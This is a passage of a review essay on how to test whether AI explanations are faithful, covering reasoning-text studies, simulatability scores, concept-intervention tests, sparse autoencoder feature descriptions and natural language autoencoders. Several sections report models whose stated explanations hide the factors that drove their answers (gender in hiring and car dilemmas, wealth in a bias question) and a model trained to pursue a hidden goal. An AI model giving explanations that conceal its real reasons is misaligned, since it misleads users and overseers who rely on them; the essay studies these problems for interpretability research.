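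The last column is a relevance score for a question about the model, and it gives higher scores to the wrong explanations. The score is lowest for the text that DeepSeek-R1 wrote before its answer and highest for an argument by a model that played no part in producing the answer. The reasoning text may not be faithful either, but it at least had a chance to influence the answer.

In Palod and colleagues' study, people who saw the reasoning text accepted many more right answers than people who saw nothing, and almost the same number of wrong ones. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that reasoning text makes people accept answers whether or not they are correct. The conclusion better fits the results for people who saw the later argument for the answer, but each percentage is based on only about 100 judgments, so a difference of four points could easily be chance.

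The format of the text affects readers too. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) had GPT-5 solve problems in six formats and kept the 27 it got right in every format. They planted one error in some of the texts and asked 50 people to find the error or report that there was none. A false alarm is a report of an error in a correct text.

| Format | Preferred overall | False alarms | Located the planted error |
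|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Plain step-by-step text | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Most common of several solutions | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
| Plan, then solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| Series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| General template, then solution | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

Plain text did best on both measures of error detection, but slightly more people preferred a plan followed by a solution (13 to 11). The differences in false alarms may also come from only a few people, since each format had at most 50 judgments, divided between correct and flawed texts.

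Lim and colleagues emphasize that participants most often chose the series of smaller problems as the best format for locating errors, although it had the most false alarms. The participants were partly right, because they located the planted error in that format 90.5% of the time, the second-highest rate of any format.

None of this measures faithfulness, and Lim and colleagues don't treat the texts as faithful records. GPT-5 had not made the planted errors, so readers who found them learned about the text but not about how the model solved the problem. Outside an experiment, a text containing a mistake may faithfully record a mistaken calculation. Levy and colleagues found that readers are also poor at judging which steps depend on which. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), participants complained that reasoning texts were long and repetitive, and some checked the steps by searching the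 web or using their own knowledge. Such checks can show whether a step is true, but not whether the model relied on it.

Whether an explanation improves people's decisions also depends on the task. In *The Persuasion Paradox*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied short written explanations rather than reasoning text. On logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam, people who saw an AI's answer with an explanation were right 72.5% of the time, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only the answer. People who saw explanations also corrected more of the AI's mistakes (47.5% against 27.5%). On visual puzzles, explanations raised accuracy only from 53.5% to 57.0%, and people who saw them corrected 16.2% of the AI's mistakes, compared with 37.5% for people who instead saw the probability the AI gave each option.

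The paper originally claimed that fluent explanations make people more confident without reliably making them more accurate. Its newer title, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, leaves out this paradox, which is sensible given the LSAT results. The study measures reliance and accuracy, not faithfulness. In its first puzzle experiment, an image-recognition network chose the answers and Claude 3.7, a separate language model, wrote the explanations.

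## Explanations that help predict what a model will do

Simulatability is how well an observer who has the explanation can predict the model's outputs. Of the common measures, it comes closest to measuring both relevance and faithfulness. The observer has to learn something from the explanation, and, unlike tests of user performance, simulatability tests compare the observer's predictions with the model's real outputs.

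The example of the two banks that refused a low earner in district Z shows the advantage of testing predictions over collecting ratings. An observer who believes "your income was too low" will expect both banks to approve her at $45,000. That prediction is wrong for model B, where the explanation is false, so the explanation scores worse there.

An observer asked to predict the same output that an explanation came with might find the answer in the explanation. Most recent studies therefore use counterfactual simulation. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) defines this as a task in which the observer sees the original input, output and explanation, and then predicts the model's behavior on a changed input.

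### Bacon and pork belly in Casablanca

In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) applied counterfactual simulation to explanations in ordinary prose. They asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca. It answered yes, explaining that a BLT contains bacon and that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect it to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but GPT-4 said it wasn't.

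They turned such cases into a score called precision:

1. Language models write about ten related questions for each explanation.
2. People judge whether the explanation implies an answer to each question. If the explanation is "omnivores can use chopsticks", it implies that pigs can. If it is "omnivores can eat meat", it implies nothing about pigs and chopsticks, and the researchers discard that question.
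3. The model answers the remaining questions.
4. Precision is the share of those answers that match what the explanation implied.

If an explanation implies answers to six questions and the model gives four of them, its precision is 4/6, or about 0.67.

On yes-or-no questions that require several facts, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% for GPT-4. Whether the model wrote the explanation before or after its answer made no clear difference. To check the method, the researchers also made a model justify the answer it had rejected. Precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%, so the score can detect a bad explanation.

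They also had people rate each explanation's plausibility, based on whether it was factually correct and logically coherent. Across four explanations of the same answer or its rival, the correlation between plausibility and precision averaged 0.012 (0.021 for ranks). Different people's plausibility ratings had a correlation of 0.388, so the ratings weren't just noise. But fewer than 60% of the generated questions were usable, which left only about six per explanation and made the precision scores noisy too. Such noise pulls a correlation toward zero, so the true correlation may be somewhat higher, but ratings would still have been a very poor substitute for checking the model's answers.

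The precision measure has no control condition in which observers make predictions without seeing the explanation. Such observers might also have predicted 80% of GPT-4's answers, since many of the questions have an obvious answer.

### How much the explanation adds

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, supply the control by having each observer predict twice. The observers are five language models, called predictors. A predictor first sees the original question, the model's answer and the changed question. It then makes a second prediction with the model's self-explanation as well. If A₀ is the accuracy without explanations and A₁ is the accuracy with them, then

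normalized simulatability gain = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀).

Suppose accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.79. The explanations have added 0.09 out of a possible 0.30, so the normalized gain is 0.30. A gain of 1 would mean the explanations made every prediction correct, and a negative gain means they made the predictions worse.

The study covered 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets. Six are tables of records, for example about heart patients, employees or bank customers. For these, the changed question uses another record from the same table that differs in at most two features. The seventh dataset consists of dilemmas about self-driving cars. The table shows results for five of the models. The last column gives the share of explanations after which all five predictors were wrong.

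| Model | Accuracy without explanations | Accuracy with explanations | Normalized gain | All predictors wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% | 5.8% |

Explanations helped predict the behavior of all 18 models, with average normalized gains between 11.0% and 36.5%. Gains varied widely by subject, with a mean of 42.8% on diabetes but only 6.0% on the driving dilemmas, where Gemma 3 12B had a gain of −30.4%.

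Mayne and colleagues call an explanation "highly misleading" if every predictor gets the changed question wrong after reading it. Across the ten models they list, this happened in 5.8% to 15.1% of cases. The definition doesn't require the predictors to have been right beforehand, so some of these explanations failed to correct a mistake instead of causing one.

In one such case, a car with failed brakes could continue into a barrier and kill the four men in the car, or swerve and kill four women crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose to continue. It explained that keeping the current course is generally better than swerving, and that a car shouldn't deliberately hit pedestrians. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 also gave a principle against active harm, then reversed its choice when the genders were swapped.

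This looks like a hidden preference for saving women, but the study recorded only one answer to each question, so it can't rule out random choice, which would also sometimes produce a reversal. In another evenly balanced dilemma, GPT-5.2 wrote that it was choosing arbitrarily. Either way, a reader who took the stated principle seriously would have predicted the wrong answer.

### Borrowing another model's explanation

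A positive gain doesn't show that an explanation contains anything specific to the model. Without explanations, the predictors overestimated how often the model's answer would change. When the answer stayed the same, Qwen3-32B wrongly predicted a change 38.8% of the time, and explanations cut this to 20.4%. Any sensible argument for the original answer might have had a similar effect.

To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer to the original question. The answers had to match because otherwise the borrowed explanation would have supported an answer the first model hadn't given. If self-explanations helped only by conveying general good sense, the borrowed ones should have helped just as much.

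In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave her job. In its explanation, GPT-5.2 put most weight on how recently she had joined, while Sonnet 4.5 emphasized her low salary and entry-level position despite her age and degree. In the changed question, she had a higher degree and had been at the company for three to five years. GPT-5.2 now predicted that she would stay, while Sonnet 4.5 still predicted that she would leave. All five predictors correctly predicted each model's new answer from that model's own explanation, but not from the other model's.

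The average effect was much smaller. The table gives the normalized gain for the top three models in each family.

| Family | Own explanations | Borrowed explanations | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

All five differences are statistically significant, but explanations borrowed from other models produced about 88% to 95% of the gain. So most of what helped the predictors was available from a model that had no part in producing the answer. A normalized gain of 35% would greatly overstate how much an explanation reveals specifically about the model that gave it.

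Mayne and colleagues take the remaining difference as evidence that models have privileged access to their own decision-making. A simpler possibility is that GPT-5.2 has learned to treat short tenure as important, which could shape both its predictions about employees and what it writes about them. Its explanations would then predict its answers better than Sonnet's explanations do, even if it had no access to how it reached a particular answer.

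Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for privileged access in a different way and found no evidence of it. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict whether an edit to a prompt would change a model's behavior. Each learned to predict the other model as well as that model learned to predict itself. Both models are small and answered yes-or-no questions about edits instead of writing explanations, so the result doesn't refute the earlier one, though it does make the less demanding explanation more plausible.

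### Who predicts, and what they have to predict

The normalized gain also depends on the predictor. Across all 18 models, explanations raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 65.0% to 76.9%, a normalized gain of 34%, and Gemini 3 Flash's from 79.4% to 84.2%, a normalized gain of 23%. The predictors still largely agreed on how to rank the models.

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) found the same pattern on yes-or-no questions. Explanations raised a weaker language model's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and a stronger one's by about 15, and they also helped human participants.

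A measure that includes relevance should produce such differences, since relevance depends on the audience. Length may matter for the same reason. Mayne and colleagues compared the explanations that the Qwen 3 models wrote for users with the models' reasoning text. The explanations gave higher gains, even though they averaged 135 words and the reasoning text averaged 722. The reasoning text may have contained the same information in a form that was harder for the predictors to use.

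A language model can also do well as an observer without using the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict the output of text classifiers. The classifier had misclassified half of the test texts, so an observer that always gave the correct label would score 0.5. Some observers scored above 0.7 on several datasets when they knew only the task and the class names. They had apparently solved the task themselves and made many of the same mistakes as the classifier. Adding explanations changed few of their predictions.

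One remedy is to hide the class names behind labels such as "Class_0". Poché and colleagues show that this creates another shortcut. A sham explanation that only revealed which label stood for "surgeon" beat all the genuine methods they compared it with, even though it contained nothing about how the classifier worked. They recommend including such a sham as a control and testing more of the cases the classifier gets wrong.

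The choice of changed inputs matters at least as much. In Mayne and colleagues' study, the gain shrank as they allowed more features to change. They also object that questions like Chen and colleagues' can test something other than faithfulness. Suppose a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea by comparing their weights, and the next question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. To predict the answer, an observer has to know what weight the model would give for a dollar bill, which even a perfectly faithful explanation of the first answer needn't mention.

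How much training improves explanations can depend heavily on the inputs. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) rewards a model for reasoning text that lets an observer predict the model's answer to a changed question. According to Karvonen and colleagues, the method gained 35 points when the change involved a planted hint but only 2 points on more general questions.

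The gain can fall even when the explanations stay equally accurate. *Self-CTRL* (2026) trained models to behave as their explanations said they would. This raised the predictor's accuracy without explanations from 73.0% to 78.5%. In the invented example above, if accuracy without explanations rose from 0.70 to 0.75 and accuracy with them stayed at 0.79, the normalized gain would fall from 0.30 to 0.16. A developer who looked only at the gain might conclude that the explanations had become less faithful.

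### Predicting behavior without describing the process

Karvonen and colleagues explicitly treat an explanation as a claim about behavior, not about internal computation. One of their cases involves a short program with a function called randomNum, whose two inputs are named "max" and "min". Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of numbers the function could return in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", it made the mistake once in 30. "The model was misled by the names" is a well-supported explanation of when the error occurs and would help a programmer avoid it, but it doesn't describe what happens inside the model between reading the names and writing the wrong range.

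Simulatability can't show whether an explanation accurately describes a model's internal steps. He and colleagues built two networks that produce the same outputs through different internal steps, and any explanation would get the same simulatability score for both.

### Changing one concept at a time

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) also change the input and run the model again. They use the results to check whether the factors an explanation mentions are the ones that affect the answer, without having an observer predict the results.

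In one example, GPT-3.5 compared two candidates for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman, and preferred the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When the researchers swapped only the candidates' genders, the model preferred the other candidate, who was now the woman, in 70% of trials. Its explanations cited age, traits and skills, but never gender.

The full method uses a second language model to list the concepts in a question, such as the candidates' ages, and to rewrite the question with one concept removed or replaced. The model under test answers each version 50 times. A concept's effect is

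the average over rewritten versions of D(answers to that version ‖ answers to the original),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of answers have the same proportions and grows as they differ. The researchers also record how often the explanations imply that the concept mattered. Faithfulness is the correlation between these two numbers across the concepts in the question.

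One question describes a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with measurements while the rich man checks the oven, and the model has to identify who is incompetent or answer "undetermined".

| Concept | GPT-3.5: effect | GPT-3.5: cited | GPT-4o: effect | GPT-4o: cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.37 | 100% | 0.03 | 100% |
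| What they had signed up for | 0.04 | 2% | 0.03 | 0% |
| The men's wealth | 0.28 | 2% | 0.64 | 0% |
| Faithfulness for the question | 0.72 | | −0.34 | |

Both models almost always answered "undetermined" and explained that the situation was ambiguous. When the researchers removed the information about wealth, both often chose the man who asked for help, although the situation was no less ambiguous. Matton and colleagues suggest that safety training had made the models cautious about questions that mention social identity, and that the explanations left this out.

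A decent correlation can also hide a serious omission. GPT-3.5's explanations almost never cited wealth, which had a large effect, but they still scored 0.72 because they cited what the men were doing.

On 30 questions designed to bring out social bias, faithfulness was 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.56 for GPT-4o. On 30 medical exam questions, it was 0.50 for GPT-3.5, 0.30 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.34 for GPT-4o. GPT-3.5, the oldest of the three models, scored highest on both sets, but the uncertainty is large. On the social bias questions, the 90% intervals were 0.42 to 1.00 for GPT-3.5 and 0.24 to 0.86 for GPT-4o, so the ranking could easily be wrong.

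This test is better than simulatability at finding which part of an explanation misleads. But it only checks whether an explanation cites a concept, so an explanation that says a candidate's age counted against her scores the same as one that says it counted in her favor. An observer trying to predict the model would soon notice the difference.

Changing one concept at a time can also miss factors that work in combination, and it can produce impossible cases. When Mayne and colleagues applied the method to cancer records, it generated a patient in her thirties who had gone through menopause at 40 or later. They use real records to avoid this, but in real records a factor the model uses may be closely correlated with one it doesn't use. If nearly everyone in district Z earned less than $30,000 and nearly everyone elsewhere earned more, "your income was too low" would predict model B's decisions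 very well. An edited application that raised the woman's income and kept her address would show that the explanation was false, even if no such person had ever applied.

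## Descriptions of features inside a language model

Networks with the same outputs can work differently inside, so descriptions of a model's internal parts need their own tests. Describing one part of a language model as "days of the week" could mean that the part is active when the text mentions a day of the week, or that the model uses the part to deal with days of the week. The usual scores test only the first claim.

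### Neurons and sparse autoencoders

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers for every token (a word or part of a word). A neuron is a unit inside a layer that outputs a single number, its activity. Many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, which makes them hard to describe. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because a model represents more concepts than a layer has neurons, so each concept is a pattern across many numbers and the patterns overlap.

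A sparse autoencoder is a separate, simpler network that tries to pull these patterns apart. It approximates the list x that a layer produces as

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ,

where each d is a fixed pattern, called a feature, and each z is the strength of that feature at the current token. Training rewards a close approximation in which most of the strengths are zero. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders with 73,728 features on one layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. In one of their main settings, about 160 features are active at a time. As Šekrst and Geld point out, nothing in this training rewards features that people can understand, so someone has to name them afterward.

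### Writing a description and scoring it

There are far too many features to name by hand, so researchers have another language model do it. Korznikov and colleagues use a typical procedure:

1. They collect up to 15 texts in which the feature is most active.
2. GPT-4o-mini reads them and writes a short description, such as "sentiment terms" or "math expressions".
3. A separate GPT-4o-mini sees the description and 100 texts. The feature is active in half of them.
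4. It predicts, for each text, whether the feature is active. The score is the share of correct predictions, so guessing earns about 0.5.

This resembles a simulatability test, except that the observer predicts the feature's activation instead of the model's output. Unlike people's ratings, the score depends on the model, but only on when the feature is active, not on how the feature affects the model's output.

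For example, the spam filter that reacts only to the sender's address could contain a unit that activates whenever an email mentions prizes. The description "mentions of prizes" would then get a perfect score, even though switching the unit off would not change which emails the filter throws out.

### Two tests of neuron descriptions

The method began with neurons in 2023, when Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 describe about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters. They scored each description by the correlation between the neuron's real activity and the activity GPT-4 predicted from the description. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) checked 300 of the roughly 1,700 descriptions that scored at least 0.8.

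The first test measured whether the descriptions matched the neurons' activity, using sentences that contained words fitting the description and sentences that had made the neuron active. On average, a neuron was active for 64% of the words that fit its description, and only 50% of the words that made it active fit the description. For example, a neuron that GPT-4 had described as "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" and to a sentence about the Declaration of Independence, but not to "Thursday". The average F1 score, which combines the two percentages, was 0.56, compared with zero for descriptions paired with random neurons.

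Huang and colleagues explain how a bad description can get a high score from GPT-4. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" and its description is "years 2000 and 2001". The score used ten texts, five that activated the neuron most and five chosen at random. If "2001" appears in one text in a thousand, the chance that any of the five random texts contains it is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%. The description is wrong about half of what it covers, but it would almost always get a perfect score. Korznikov and colleagues' procedure has the same weakness, since even 50 random texts would have only about a 5% chance of including "2001".

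The second test intervened on the neurons using a form of activation patching. For example, if a group of neurons represents years, copying their activity from a run on "The year after 2000 is" into a run on "The year after 2023 is" should make the model answer 2001. Huang and colleagues used tasks like this for numbers, verbs, times and places, and altered between 1% and 100% of a layer's neurons, starting with those whose descriptions had the highest scores. On most tasks, these neurons changed the answer about as often as randomly chosen ones, and only those chosen by their descriptions of numbers changed it more often.

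The neurons mattered to the answers, so the fault was in the descriptions. When the researchers chose neurons whose activity closely followed the concept, the effects were much larger. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons chosen this way accounted for 80% of the effect. But no single neuron changed the model's behavior in any task they tried, so a description of one neuron may be too narrow to explain much. Autoencoder features partly address this problem because they are patterns across a whole layer.

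### Readable features in models that have learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, gave autoencoders the kind of check that researchers had used on image heat maps. They worked with Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each size they compared five versions:

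- The ordinary trained model.
- A model in which random numbers with the same mean and variance replaced all the trained weights.
- The same, but with the trained embeddings left in place. Embeddings are the lists of numbers that represent tokens.
- The model as it was before training began.
- A control in which the trained model received fresh random numbers in place of every token, so that the same word never looked the same twice.

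They trained autoencoders on 100 million tokens of text for each version and had Llama 3.1 70B describe 100 features from each autoencoder. In the main scoring task, a language model received texts with certain tokens marked and used a feature's description to judge whether the marks were in the right places.

For the largest model, the score curves of the trained and randomized versions overlapped, while the control stayed close to chance. The randomized versions of the smallest model scored relatively low, and the gap between trained and randomized versions narrowed as the models grew. Measures of how well the autoencoder reconstructed the layer's numbers were also often similar for trained and randomized models.

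One reason may be that a random layer scrambles its input but preserves the information in it. If the input is x = Dz, where z is a list of concepts that is mostly zeros, then multiplying by random weights W gives Wx = (WD)z, so the same list z can still be found even though the layer is untrained. Heap and colleagues found some support for this in toy models, but left open whether it explains the results for Pythia.

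The descriptions of a random model's features may be true, since a feature may really be active whenever a certain word appears. Heap and colleagues accept that an autoencoder might faithfully describe the simple processing that a random network does, but their result shows that a high score is not evidence of a learned computation. They recommend treating the common metrics as "useful but insufficient proxies" and routinely including random models as a control.

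They also found a measure that did separate the trained models from the random ones. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, while in the random models, features typically responded to one or a few tokens at every depth. Trained models therefore seem to have more abstract features, although the average description score doesn't show this.

### Random patterns in the autoencoder

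Korznikov and colleagues kept the language model intact and randomized parts of the autoencoder instead. One version fixed the patterns d at random values, another fixed the weights that determine when each feature is active, and a third let each pattern change only slightly from a random starting point. Descriptions of features from the third version scored 0.88, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained autoencoder.

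Another test, called causal editing, intervenes on the features. It starts from a statement such as "Paris is in France" and replaces some of the feature strengths for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A successful edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same. The columns in the table come from two types of autoencoder.

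| Autoencoder | Reconstruction | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 to 0.74 |
| Patterns kept near random starting points | 0.79 | Up to 0.78 |
| Fixed random patterns | 0.58 | 0.57 to 0.62 |
| Fixed random weights for when features are active | 0.60 | 0.63 |

Korznikov and colleagues go too far in concluding that causal editing alone can't distinguish learned features from random ones, because the version that matched the trained autoencoder was only partly random. Its patterns had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, so training could still determine up to 36% of a pattern's squared length. The two versions with fixed random parts did clearly worse. Their scores also make them look better than they were, because an edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5 by leaving all the other facts alone.

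The results show that an intervention score needs a random control as much as a description score does. Causal editing also doesn't test any particular description. A trained program selects which of the thousands of features to swap, so an edit can succeed even if every feature has the wrong description.

A further experiment used data generated from 3,200 invented features, so the features that the autoencoders found could be checked against the true ones. Under the more realistic of two settings, all four types of autoencoder reproduced 71% of the variation in the data, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and the fourth recovered 43%.

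### Turning internal activity into sentences

Some newer methods have a language model write about the activity directly, without a list of features. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trains models to answer questions about another model's activity. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) reports that such models are often vague and make things up.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) uses two modified copies of the model being explained. One copy, the verbalizer, receives the numbers from one layer at one token and describes them in a few short paragraphs. The other, the reconstructor, receives only this text and predicts the original numbers. The pair is trained to reduce the difference between the original and predicted numbers, and in the finished versions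 the predictions capture 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals.

The verbalizer's sentences have been useful in practice. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to an English prompt, and the sentences suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in the original language.

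The same sentences often contain false statements. Given a passage about a Korean dynasty, for example, the verbalizer may name a king the passage doesn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that false statements about the text remained about as common throughout training, even as reconstruction improved. They advise reading the output for themes and giving more weight to claims that recur at several tokens. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) limited the growth of such errors in three other model families by changing what the training rewards.

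Šekrst and Geld argue that the problem is using reconstruction as the standard, because a sentence can contain enough information to identify a state without correctly describing what the state does. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested a version of this argument by using the reconstructor to judge which of several texts best matched the real activity. The verbalizer's text beat texts about other conversations in all 320 comparisons. Against copies of itself with one claim made false, it won only 60.2% of 35 comparisons, which could easily be chance given the standard error of 6.7 points.

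This test assumes the verbalizer's original text was true, although that text often contains false details. But Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, also found that better reconstruction doesn't guarantee better explanations. They gave Qwen3-8B math problems to answer immediately and checked whether the verbalizer's text mentioned a plausible solution technique. It did so more often early in training and then less often, while reconstruction kept improving.

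### What the input text already reveals

A description of a model's activity may only repeat or interpret the text that the model was reading. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested two earlier methods against a control in which the model that normally reads the activity got the original text instead. The table shows average accuracy on questions about facts such as a country's currency.

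| What the model receives | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Activity, after training to read it (LIT) | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Activity, without such training (Patchscopes) | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Only the text | 0.64 | 0.68 |

Neither method did better than the control, so success on these questions is no evidence of access to anything inside the model.

Li and colleagues then taught a model facts about invented people and tested whether the two methods could read those facts from its activity. Both scored zero on all six kinds of fact. In the reverse experiment, only the model reading the activity had learned the facts, and it reported them with 12% to 50% accuracy. Some of these answers may have been lucky guesses, but none can have come from the knowledge of the model being described.

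Natural language autoencoders have done better on related tests. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age group, the period in which a book was written, or an essay writer's native language. For almost all of the 32 ways of asking, Qwen was more accurate when it read the verbalizer's sentences than when it read the text itself. The information was available in the text, since the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen by reading it. The sentences therefore contained information that Qwen didn't report when asked, but the verbalizer may have inferred some of it itself.

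*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) provides the clearest evidence that the sentences depend on the model. The experiment used copies of a model, each trained to hint at a different secret word without saying it. When three copies processed the same text, a verbalizer trained only on the original model produced a different answer for each. As with the two lenders, only the models differed, so a verbalizer that merely reconstructed the text would have given the same answer each time.

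A description can depend on the model without explaining its behavior. Karvonen and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation and predict whether a given edit to the prompt would change another model's behavior. Giving Claude access to descriptions of autoencoder features, an activation oracle or a natural language autoencoder did not improve its predictions for either of the two models they studied. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both what the edit changed and the behavior. But where the edit did change the behavior, the natural language autoencoder's outputs explicitly stated that one caused the other in only 0.6% of cases.

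Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a more positive result with a model trained to pursue a hidden goal. AI agents found the goal more often when they could use the natural language autoencoder, while ordinary autoencoder features didn't reliably help. But behavior deliberately trained into a model may be easier to detect than behavior that arises on its own.

### Testing what a feature does

One fair defense of description scores is that they were only meant to measure readability, meaning whether a feature follows a pattern that people can put into words. By that standard, the high scores for random Pythia models are not mistakes. But anyone who defends the scores this way can't also use a high score as evidence that the model relies on the feature.

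Intervention tests can provide that evidence. Šekrst and Geld's best example comes from Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, who asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A feature associated with Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers suppressed this feature and replaced it with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the description "Texas" had been wrong, the swap would probably not have produced that answer. The test is somewhat weaker because the features belonged to a substitute network trained to imitate Haiku, but the changed answer came from Haiku itself.

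A convincing test of this kind would need to show that changing the feature alters the behavior its description predicts and leaves unrelated behavior alone. It would also need to show that equally large changes to random features don't have the same effect, because a large enough disturbance might alter the answer whatever the feature represents. Huang and colleagues' second comparison, with neurons chosen by their activity, is also useful because it shows whether there was an effect that the descriptions could have been used to find.

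Researchers can test sentences in a similar way. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the verbalizer's text suggested that the model planned to rhyme it with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote the text to be about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activity. About half the time, the model changed its rhyme to fit. The added numbers might only have made the word "mouse" more likely, so the researchers also tried an edit that didn't name the new answer. Opus 4.6 had been giving even numbers when asked for odd ones, because its instructions contained a formula that rewarded even numbers. Changing "rewarded" to "penalized" in the verbalizer's text produced more odd numbers than adding random numbers to the model's activity did.

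Šekrst and Geld accept that this connects the internal state to the model's choice, but not that the state is a belief about rewards. The added numbers may work like an instruction that even numbers are penalized. A useful further control would be to edit a statement that the verbalizer had made up. If that steered the model just as well, successful steering would not be evidence that the original sentence was true.
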